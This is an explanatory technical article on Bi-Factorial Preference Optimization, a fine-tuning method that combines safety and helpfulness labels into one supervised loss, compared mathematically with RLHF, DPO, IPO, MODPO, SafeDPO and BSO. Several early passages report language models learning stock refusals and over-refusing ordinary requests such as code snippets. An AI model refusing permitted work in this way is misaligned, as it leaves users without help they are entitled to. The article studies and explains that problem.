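# Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO): training a language model for safety and helpfulness with one supervised objective

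## What problem does BFPO address, and which earlier methods does it build on?

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) fine-tunes large language models to be safer and more helpful in the same round of training. Wenxuan Zhang and Mohamed Elhoseiny of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) developed it with Philip Torr and Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford. The usual way to pursue both goals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a separate reward model, or automatic scorer, for each. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces those reward models with a formula that assigns each pair of responses a target number, and trains the language model to match it.

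Zhang and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2024, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a spotlight for 2025. Zhang and colleagues claim that their simpler training has the same optimum as RLHF with a combined reward for safety and helpfulness. They also claim that it outperforms existing methods on both goals and matches the safety of labor-intensive methods with less than 10% of the computation, human prompting and annotation.

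### The conflict between safety and helpfulness

Fine-tuning on human preferences makes a model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. A model that refuses every request would be safe but useless. To illustrate the conflict, Zhang and colleagues gave four models two prompts: a request for a code snippet of a Python loop, and a question about whether cocaine or heroin feels better. Three of the models were trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that uses pairs of responses in which the better one is marked. The fourth was trained with BFPO.

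| Training | Python loop | Cocaine or heroin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | Gives a working loop | Compares the euphoria from the two drugs |
| DPO on safety data | Remarks that Python has loops, without code | Declines to answer and warns of addiction |
| DPO on a plain mix of both | Lists types of loop, without code | Replies that it depends on the person and describes the energy cocaine may give |
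| BFPO on both | Gives a working loop | Replies that neither feels better and advises against drug use |

The model trained on the mix does badly on both prompts. Zhang and colleagues say it refuses to write code, though its answer is closer to an unhelpful reply than a refusal. The two prompts illustrate this failure but are too few to show how common it is.

A likely cause is that DPO receives preference labels without the criterion behind them. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In a helpfulness dataset "better" means more helpful, and in a safety dataset it means safer. *Safe RLHF* (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2023), which addresses the same conflict with reward models, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better structured.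 A rater judging helpfulness would pick the complete answer, and a rater judging harmlessness would pick the refusal. If both labels entered one training set, they would push the model in opposite directions on the same pair.

The clash is usually less direct, because the two datasets tend to contain different prompts. The preferred answers are complete and compliant in one dataset and cautious in the other, so the model has to infer from the prompt which kind to give. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) treats DPO on such a blend as a weighted sum of two DPO losses. According to its analysis, models often learn uninformative stock refusals as a shortcut during the safety updates, which severely reduces their helpfulness.

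Yuntao Bai and colleagues encountered a similar problem with RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they attributed it to over-optimizing for harmlessness while under-optimizing for helpfulness. A model only needs to recognize harmful requests to give a reply like "I can't answer that", and they expected this to be easier to learn than helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

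Changing the proportions does not remove the disagreement. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the share of training pairs on which two goals conflict and found that the best available trade-offs between the goals got worse as that share rose. With conflict in 90% of pairs, one DPO-based method performed about as well as the model before any preference training. That method trains a separate model for each goal and then blends their weights, so keeping the datasets apart during training did not prevent this.

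### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF turns human comparisons into a numerical score and then trains the language model to score well. Developers begin by training the reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Under this formula, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

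$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, then generates responses for the reward model to score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

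$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized, so a smaller value allows more of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

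Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate reward model for each goal and replaces $r$ with a combination of their scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the expense to the safety reward model, which needs many unsafe responses from the specific model being trained. Developers usually collect these responses by red teaming, a laborious search for prompts that elicit them.

A single reward model trained on both kinds of data would need fewer resources, but helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict inside it. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, and found that the mixed models often did worse than those trained on one kind. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with either goal were associated with both. When they copied the activity of these shared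 neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpfulness-only model moved its scores in the opposite direction to activity from a harmlessness-only model. The models came from two older or smaller families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so the result may not apply to the largest models. The goals also don't conflict everywhere, since harmlessness-only models beat helpfulness-only models on tests that penalize superficially helpful but misleading answers.

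### The log-ratio gap

Even with one reward, RLHF involves training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout. DPO avoids most of this work by using a known solution to the KL-penalized objective. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the response's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the RLHF objective for each prompt can be rearranged into $\tau \log Z(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

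The obstacle is $Z(x)$, because a language model has far too many possible responses to sum over. It cancels, however, in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The quantity that remains is the log-ratio gap, $h$:

$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

The gap expresses how much more the policy favors $y$ over $y'$ than the reference model does. It is 0 at the start of training, when the two models are identical. If training triples the probability of $y$ and halves that of $y'$, the gap becomes $\log 6$, or about 1.8. For the optimal policy, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

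$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\tau}$$

BFPO is based on this equation. A trainer can compute $h$ by running two existing responses through the policy and the reference model. A trainer who also knows or assumes the reward difference for the pair therefore has a target for $h$ and can train the policy by ordinary supervised learning.

### DPO and IPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the equation to remove the reward model. They replaced the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\tau h$, which turns the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the DPO loss is

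$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\tau\, h_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)$$

(The coefficient $\beta$ in DPO is written as $\tau$ in BFPO and IPO.) Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The pairs can come from a public dataset, so the policy does not have to generate responses during training. DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF in the DPO paper's tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

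*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that DPO still relies on a specific link between preferences and log-ratios, an assumption it keeps from RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed how that link can fail. If every comparison in the data favors $y$ over $y'$, the Bradley-Terry formula can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. The optimal policy then gives $y'$ a probability of zero whatever the value of $\tau$, so the KL penalty no longer has any effect.

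Raters can all agree on a pair even when people in general are divided. If 80% of people prefer $y$, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and many datasets record only one judgment per pair. Standard RLHF may suffer less from this because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, its reward models underfit the data in practice and never reach the extreme values. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unintended protection.

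Their remedy, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first posted in October 2023, is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It takes as its reward the probability that a response wins a comparison. That probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward has no ceiling. The loss, up to a constant factor, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

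The target of $1/(2\tau)$ comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the gap is $1/\tau$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. The value that best fits both is halfway between them.

Because the loss is a square, it rises again once $h$ passes the target. A finite gap leaves the losing response with some probability, and $\tau$ controls how much. With two possible answers, a reference model that gives each 50%, and data that always favor the same one, IPO's optimal policy gives the favored answer about 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and about 99% when $\tau$ is 0.1. DPO's gives it 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small policies on toy problems with three possible answers. DPO also drove the probability of an answer to zero if that answer had never won a comparison. This matters for language models because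 most of their possible responses will never appear in the data as winners. The paper left tests on language models to later work.

IPO also controls the policy only partially. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO both constrain the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model's. For example, $h$ does not change if training halves the probability of both responses. BFPO also trains on $h$, so it has the same limitation.

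### A second preference order

The only information DPO and IPO use about each pair is which response won. IPO then gives every pair the same positive target. This works when a single ranking captures everything the trainer wants from the model. Safety adds a second ranking, and the serial-killer example shows that the two rankings can order the same pair differently. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes the limitation as structural, because reducing several criteria to one binary comparison necessarily discards information about the trade-offs between them.

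Training on the helpfulness ranking alone will teach the model to give the complete answer about serial killing, while a safe-or-unsafe label alone cannot distinguish a useful safe answer from a bare refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore use both. BFPO keeps the squared loss on $h$, but its target depends on the safety of the two responses and becomes negative when the more helpful one is harmful and the other is safe.

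## How does BFPO turn two kinds of labels into one training objective?

BFPO adds a safety label to each response in a preference pair, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Zhang and colleagues combine these labels with the helpfulness preferences by ranking responses on both criteria together, then deriving each pair's target from the ranking.

### The combined ranking

Their guiding principle is to prefer safe responses and to value helpfulness only in those. This gives an order of four kinds of response, which they illustrate with answers about heroin:

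| Rank | Kind of response | Their term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe and helpful | Desired | Advises against heroin and urges anyone struggling with addiction to seek professional help |
| 2 | Safe but unhelpful | Acceptable | Only advises against heroin |
| 3 | Unsafe and unhelpful | Neutral | Names the most common way of taking it |
| 4 | Unsafe and helpful | Hateful | Explains how to obtain it |

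In this order, more helpful responses rank higher if they are safe and lower if they are unsafe, because a detailed harmful answer is worse than a vague one. Zhang and colleagues chose the order based on principle rather than fitting it to human judgments.

### The labeling function

The labeling function gives each pair a number that fits the ranking:

$$g_I = \tfrac{3}{2}\, I_{\mathrm{safe}}(y^{hw}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\mathrm{safe}}(y^{hl}) - \alpha$$

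Here $y^{hw}$ is the more helpful response, $y^{hl}$ is the less helpful one, and $I_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the safety label. The shift $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments, which gives four possible values:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Value at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive value trains the policy toward the more helpful response, and a negative value trains it toward the less helpful one. The safety of the more helpful response has three times the weight of the other's. If the weights were equal and $\alpha$ were not subtracted, two safe responses would cancel to zero, and the model would learn nothing about helpfulness from the pair. Two unsafe responses give zero before the subtraction, so subtracting $\alpha$ makes their value negative.

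At $\alpha = 0.5$, a safe response beats an unsafe one by a margin of 1, whichever is more helpful. If both responses have the same safety label, the margin is 0.5. The formula ignores degree, so a slightly more helpful answer gets the same margin as a much more helpful one, and a mildly harmful answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of $\alpha$. Its main text recommends negative values for distinguishing unsafe responses. But the formula subtracts $\alpha$, so a negative value would give two unsafe responses a positive target and train the model toward the more detailed harmful answer. The appendix restricts $\alpha$ to values between 0 and 1, and the experiments use 0 to 0.9. The main text probably means that $-\alpha$ should be negative.

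### The loss and the training procedure

BFPO divides the label by the KL coefficient $\tau$ and penalizes the squared distance between the result and the log-ratio gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left(h_\pi(y^{hw},y^{hl}) - \frac{g_I}{\tau}\right)^2$$

In the main language-model experiments $\tau$ is 0.01, so the four targets are 100, 50, −50 and −100. A gap of 50 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Small changes to each token, or word piece, can produce this large factor because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For example, a change of 0.25 per token adds up to 50 over 200 tokens.

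The training procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the reference model to create the policy, and allow only selected layers to change. In the main experiments these are the second layers of the feed-forward networks, one in each block of the model.
2. Draw a batch of pairs from a safety dataset and a batch of the same size from a helpfulness dataset.
3. Compute the log-ratio gap, the target and the loss for every pair.
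4. Add up the gradients from both batches, update the policy, and return to step 2.

Using equal batches from each dataset prevents the larger one from dominating. A typical safety dataset contains both safety and helpfulness labels. A classifier can supply missing safety labels, and a ranking model can supply missing helpfulness labels.

Helpfulness datasets usually have no safety labels. Zhang and colleagues mark every response in them as safe, reasoning that people have already filtered most such data. Every helpfulness pair therefore has a target of $0.5/\tau$, the same as in IPO. If the filtering missed an unsafe response that was preferred for helpfulness, BFPO will reinforce it.

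### A worked example with four responses

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy problem with four possible responses. From most to least helpful, these are $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$, and only $y_1$ and $y_3$ are safe. The combined ranking should therefore be $y_1$, $y_3$, $y_4$, $y_2$. They trained a four-number policy on all the pairs for 1,800 steps, with $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and repeated the run five times. BFPO learned this ranking. DPO and IPO, which were told only which response in each pair was more helpful, reproduced the helpfulness order.

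The problem is small enough to solve by hand if the reference model gives every response 25% and all pairs have equal weight. The labeling function gives these targets:

| Pair | Target for the first over the second |
|---|---|
| $y_1$, $y_2$ | +1 |
| $y_1$, $y_3$ | +0.5 |
| $y_1$, $y_4$ | +1 |
| $y_2$, $y_3$ | −1 |
| $y_2$, $y_4$ | −0.5 |
| $y_3$, $y_4$ | +1 |

No policy can meet all six targets. If $y_1$ leads $y_3$ by 0.5 and $y_3$ leads $y_2$ by 1, then $y_1$ must lead $y_2$ by 1.5, but the target for that pair is 1. The policy that minimizes the squared loss is a compromise. Each response gets a score equal to the sum of its targets against the other three, divided by four, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For $y_1$ the score is $(1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625$.

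| Response | Safe? | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score at $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | Yes | 0.625 | 0.41 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | No | −0.625 | 0.12 | −0.5 |
| $y_3$ | Yes | 0.375 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| $y_4$ | No | −0.375 | 0.15 | −0.75 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, BFPO produces the desired order. The same calculation for IPO gives the helpful but unsafe $y_2$ a probability of about 27%, more than twice its probability under BFPO.

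Without the shift ($\alpha = 0$), $y_2$ wrongly ranks above $y_4$. The target for their own pair is zero, so their order depends on how each compares with the safe responses, $y_1$ and $y_3$. Both lose to $y_1$ by 1.5, but $y_2$ loses to $y_3$ by only 0.5, while $y_4$ loses to it by 1.5.

A large shift causes the opposite error. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the scores of $y_1$ and $y_3$ are 0.325 and 0.475, so the less helpful of the two safe responses ranks higher. Only values between 0.25 and 0.75 produce the desired order in this example. The appendix's wider range of 0 to 1 guarantees the right sign for each pair taken alone, but not the right order when the loss is minimized over all the pairs together.

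### The equivalence theorem

Zhang and colleagues base their claim that BFPO is equivalent to RLHF on a result by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. For a combined reward $g$, the optimal RLHF policy also minimizes the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and $(g(y) - g(y'))/\tau$. A trainer cannot minimize this distance directly, because $g$ depends on the average judgment of a large group of people. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is meant to show that BFPO's labels can replace the reward differences.

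The argument expands the square. With $t$ for the target before division by $\tau$,

$$\left(h - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2 = h^2 - \frac{2ht}{\tau} + \frac{t^2}{\tau^2}$$

The first term is the same for both kinds of target, and the last does not contain the log-ratio gap, so only the middle term can change the optimum. Since $h$ is a quantity for $y$ minus the same quantity for $y'$, that term depends on the targets only through each response's average target against other responses. The two problems therefore have the same optimum if each response's average label equals its reward, up to a constant shared by all responses.

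To compute the average label, let $s$ and $s'$ be the safety labels of $y$ and its rival $y'$, and let $w$ be 1 if $y$ is the more helpful of the two and 0 if it is not. The labeling function for $y$ over $y'$ then becomes

$$ws + ws' + \tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{3}{2}s' - \alpha(2w - 1)$$

Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign, so the order in which a pair is written makes no difference. Let $p$ be the average of $w$, which is the share of rivals that $y$ beats on helpfulness, and let $E_s$ be the average safety of the rivals. If the average of $ws'$ is $pE_s$, the average label equals the following reward, up to a constant:

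$$g(y) = \big(s + E_s - 2\alpha\big)\big(p + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The general rule for the constants in the paper's appendix gives the same result once a misprint is corrected. In the paper's notation, the printed term $2B_3B_3$ should be $2B_2B_3$. A proposition in the main text gives a different reward for shifted labels, but that reward does not reproduce the scores in the four-response example.

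The main text states the theorem for $\alpha = 0$, but the main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. With no shift, an unsafe response has a reward of $E_s(p + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which rises with helpfulness and so contradicts the combined ranking. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is $E_s(p + \tfrac{1}{2})$ for a safe response and $-(1 - E_s)(p + \tfrac{1}{2})$ for an unsafe one. Helpfulness then raises the reward of a safe response and lowers that of an unsafe one, as the ranking requires.

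A weighted sum of safety and helpfulness could not do this, because a given increase in helpfulness would raise every response's score by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for using a product. They note that some earlier methods use one reward as a threshold for the other. Meta's Llama 2 (2023), for example, switches from the helpfulness reward to the safety reward when the prompt is tagged unsafe or the safety score is below 0.15. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying the rewards approximates such a rule when they are on the same scale, and that maximizing the product has the same effect as maximizing the smaller reward.

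That is only roughly true, because rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 have a larger product than two rewards of 0.4 (0.18 versus 0.16) but a smaller minimum. The product is better seen as a plausible way to combine the goals than as a reconstruction of earlier methods.

### An unstated assumption in the proof

The average of $ws'$ is the proportion of comparisons in which $y$ is more helpful than its rival and the rival is safe. In the last step of the proof, Zhang and colleagues replace this average with the product of the separate averages, $pE_s$. This is valid if winning on helpfulness is uncorrelated with the rival's safety, an assumption they do not state. The assumption is least plausible for harmful prompts, where the most complete answers tend to be unsafe.

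Their own four-response example does not expose the problem. The replacement is inaccurate there too, but by the same amount for every response, so the error cancels and the reward formula matches the fitted scores exactly. A small change to the example removes this coincidence. Suppose that the two most helpful responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are unsafe and the other two are safe, with $\alpha$ still at 0.5. Working through the paper's equations then gives:

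| Response | Safe? | Score that minimizes the loss | Score from the reward formula, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | No | −0.625 | −0.5625 |
| $y_2$ | No | −0.375 | −0.4375 |
| $y_3$ | Yes | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| $y_4$ | Yes | 0.375 | 0.4375 |

Training and the formula rank the responses in the same order, but their values are not exactly equal. Training puts $y_3$ ahead of $y_4$ by 0.25, while the formula puts it ahead by 0.125. At $\tau = 0.01$, the log-ratio gaps would be 25 and 12.5. The gaps differ because the formula measures helpfulness against all the other responses, while the labels at $\alpha = 0.5$ reward or penalize helpfulness only in comparisons between two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

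BFPO is therefore equivalent to RLHF with the product reward only under the extra assumption. A weaker equivalence holds without it. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one fixed distribution that covers all possible responses, BFPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the average label as the reward. That reward still follows the combined ranking at $\alpha = 0.5$, but it is not the simple product in the theorem.

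### Policy samples and fixed datasets

In the theorem, both responses also come from the policy being trained, whereas BFPO trains on a fixed dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved their result for a fixed sampling distribution, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise presents IPO with a dataset sampled from a fixed policy. The expansion of the square also needs fixed sampling, because if the pairs came from the changing policy, the average of $t^2$ would change with it and the last term could no longer be ignored.

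The argument works better if the responses come from the dataset instead of the policy. $E_s$ is then the share of safe responses among those sampled for a prompt, so the composition of the data affects the reward. In the original four-response example, the gap between the two safe responses is half the share of safe responses in the data, and the gap between the two unsafe ones is half the share of unsafe responses. With equal sampling, both gaps are 0.25. If 90% of the sampled responses were safe, the gaps would be 0.45 and 0.05, and training would do little to make an unsafe answer less detailed.

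Sampling can also change which response comes first. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that no fixed sampling distribution lets IPO preserve the order of every consistent ranking. They also found that the order is preserved under any sampling if the preferences are what they call strongly transitive, meaning that the preference for a first response over a third is at least as strong as either the preference for the first over the second or that for the second over the third.

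BFPO's labels at $\alpha = 0.5$ belong to this class if the helpfulness labels form a consistent order. When the labels are rescaled to probabilities, a safe response beats an unsafe one 100% of the time, and the higher-ranked of two responses with the same safety label wins 75% of the time. The preference for a response never weakens as its competitor moves down the combined ranking. Chen and colleagues' result therefore implies that BFPO's order holds even when its data oversample some kinds of response.

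This protection assumes that the data cover every possible response, which no real dataset does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed why coverage matters using an example with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the data. The loss fixes the ratio of the two observed answers' probabilities but does not constrain the third's, so infinitely many policies minimize the loss. Almost every possible response from a language model is missing from the data, like the third answer. Whether the model is safe and helpful outside the dataset depends on how it generalizes, which the theorem does not address.

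## How does BFPO differ from DPO, IPO and other safety versions of DPO?

BFPO is most similar to IPO. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the two losses are the same on the helpfulness data because Zhang and colleagues mark every response there as safe, so any difference between the methods comes from the safety data.

### IPO

With helpfulness labels alone, IPO's target is 50 for every pair at $\tau = 0.01$. BFPO makes this target negative when the more helpful response is unsafe, and doubles its magnitude to 100 when exactly one response is safe.

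The IPO baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly resembles BFPO. Their safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, records which response in each pair is safer and which is more helpful, and they gave IPO the safer response as the winner. If only one response is safe, both methods train the policy toward it, with a target of 50 for IPO and 100 for BFPO. They can train the policy toward different responses only when both responses have the same safety label. BFPO then uses the helpfulness ranking, while the baseline uses the raters' safety ranking, so the baseline learns nothing from the safety data about which of two safe answers is more helpful.

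The doubled target matters because the reference model may already favor the harmful answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's optimum adds a constant to the reference model's log-ratio, so the winner becomes more probable than the loser only if that constant exceeds any lead the loser had. Such leads can be large. If both answers average a log-probability of −1 per token, a 100-token harmful answer leads a 170-token safe one by 70. A target of 50 would leave the harmful answer ahead by 20, while BFPO's target of 100 would put the safe answer ahead by 30.

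BFPO uses the same target for every pair of a given type, just as IPO uses one target for all pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes how IPO's single target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true reward difference is small and weakens it for pairs whose difference is large. BFPO corrects for this only to the extent that the safety labels distinguish between pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also consider it an advantage that BFPO's target does not depend on the order of the responses, whereas IPO's target is a compromise between the two orders. This difference makes the derivation neater but does not change training on two safe responses, because IPO's compromise equals BFPO's target.

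### DPO and MODPO

DPO uses only which response won. If a trainer chose winners by BFPO's combined ranking, DPO would push in the same direction as BFPO on every pair, but its loss would still have no finite target for the gap between the two responses and no way to set a larger gap when one is unsafe. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's weight in a DPO update is $\sigma(-\tau h)$, where $h$ is the gap. The weight starts at 0.5. At $\tau = 0.01$, it is still 0.38 when the gap reaches 50 and 0.27 when it reaches 100, the points at which BFPO stops widening the gap.

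Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) brings in the second goal through a reward model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first train a reward model for one goal, such as safety, and then train the policy on preference pairs for the other. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\frac{\tau\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - (1-w)\big(r_s(y_w) - r_s(y_l)\big)}{w}\right)$$

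Here $y_w$ is the more helpful response and $r_s$ is the safety reward. The formula comes from the RLHF solution for a weighted sum of the helpfulness and safety rewards, where $\tau h$ equals $w$ times the difference in helpfulness plus $1-w$ times the difference in safety. Subtracting the safety term and dividing by $w$ leaves the difference in helpfulness, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a probability.

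Suppose $w = 0.5$ and the more helpful response scores 4 points lower on safety. The expression inside $\sigma$ is $2\tau h + 4$, so the loss is close to zero from the start and the pair hardly affects the policy. If the more helpful response scores 4 points higher, the expression is $2\tau h - 4$ and the pair has a strong effect. When the more helpful response is harmful, MODPO gives the pair little weight, whereas BFPO reverses the preference. With many raters, MODPO can still reverse it, because a few votes for the safer response outweigh more votes for the harmful one that each have little weight.

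MODPO involves no reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues are mistaken when they call it highly inefficient for needing separate RLHF for each objective. It does need an extra safety reward model, but a developer can train or download one and reuse it for every choice of $w$. The reward model gives each response a graded safety score, while BFPO needs no reward model but has only a yes-or-no safety label for each response.

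### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses yes-or-no safety labels. Its goal is stricter than BFPO's because it requires that the policy never produce an unsafe response. Safe RLHF limits only the average harmfulness of responses, which permits some harmful ones if the rest are harmless enough.

The strict rule is equivalent to giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. In the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, the exponential of that reward is zero, so unsafe responses get zero probability. All the probability is divided among the safe responses, according to their probability under the reference model and their helpfulness. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because a refusal is always possible.

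With these rewards, a safe response beats an unsafe one every time, and helpfulness decides between two safe ones. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the helpfulness data before training:

1. If the more helpful response is safe, they keep the pair as it is.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap winner and loser.
3. If both responses are unsafe, they discard the pair.

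They then apply the DPO loss to the edited pairs, with a margin $\Delta$ for those in which safety differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\tau\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - m\Delta\big)$$

The value of $m$ is 1 if exactly one response is safe and 0 if both are safe. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$.

SafeDPO's margin resembles BFPO's doubled target but, unlike that target, does not change the optimum. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same for any $\Delta$, because the gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite there. The margin only strengthens the push during training. With their settings, a pair with one unsafe response starts with a weight of almost 1, compared with 0.5 for two safe responses, and the first pair's weight is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 100. BFPO's initial push is also twice as strong when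 safety differs, but it shrinks steadily to zero at the target.

Too large a margin $\Delta$ is harmful because it keeps the weight near 1 for most of training, which effectively removes DPO's weighting. Rafailov and colleagues had found that a language model can degenerate without that weighting. Kim and colleagues saw helpfulness fall at $\Delta = 50$.

BFPO's product reward is finite, so its optimal policy leaves unsafe responses some probability. In the four-response example, with $\tau = 1$, the two unsafe responses keep a combined 27%. With $\tau = 0.01$, as in the main experiments, the probability left to unsafe responses is usually negligible. A safe response's reward exceeds an unsafe one's by between 0.5 and 1.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the safe response by at least $e^{50}$. Unsafe responses remain likely only where the reference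 model favored them by an even larger factor. Real training falls short of the optimum anyway. An automatic cost model still rated about 3% of SafeDPO's test responses unsafe, although GPT-4 rated none unsafe.

### BSO's derivation of the margin

Kim and colleagues proved that the margin leaves the optimum alone, but they did not derive it from their objective. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, supplied a derivation in May 2026. Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) starts from the helpfulness reward minus a finite penalty $C$ for unsafe responses. For the optimal policy, $\tau h$ then equals the difference in helpfulness plus $C$ times the difference in safety labels. Solving for the difference in helpfulness and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

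$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\tau\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - C\big(I_{\mathrm{safe}}(y_w) - I_{\mathrm{safe}}(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

When the winner is safe and the loser is unsafe, the last term is $C$, which is the same as SafeDPO's margin. The steps are the same as in MODPO, except that a constant multiple of the safety label replaces the learned safety reward.

This derivation applies to the original helpfulness labels. If the more helpful response is unsafe, the formula adds $C$ instead of subtracting it, and a large $C$ leaves the pair with little effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues also report that a large $C$ makes training numerically unstable. They therefore swap and drop pairs as SafeDPO does and use a moderate $C$. But after the swap, the safe response is always preferred to the unsafe one, so the optimal gap under the logistic loss is again infinite for any $C$. The form of the margin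 comes from the penalized reward, but the practical algorithm no longer optimizes that reward.

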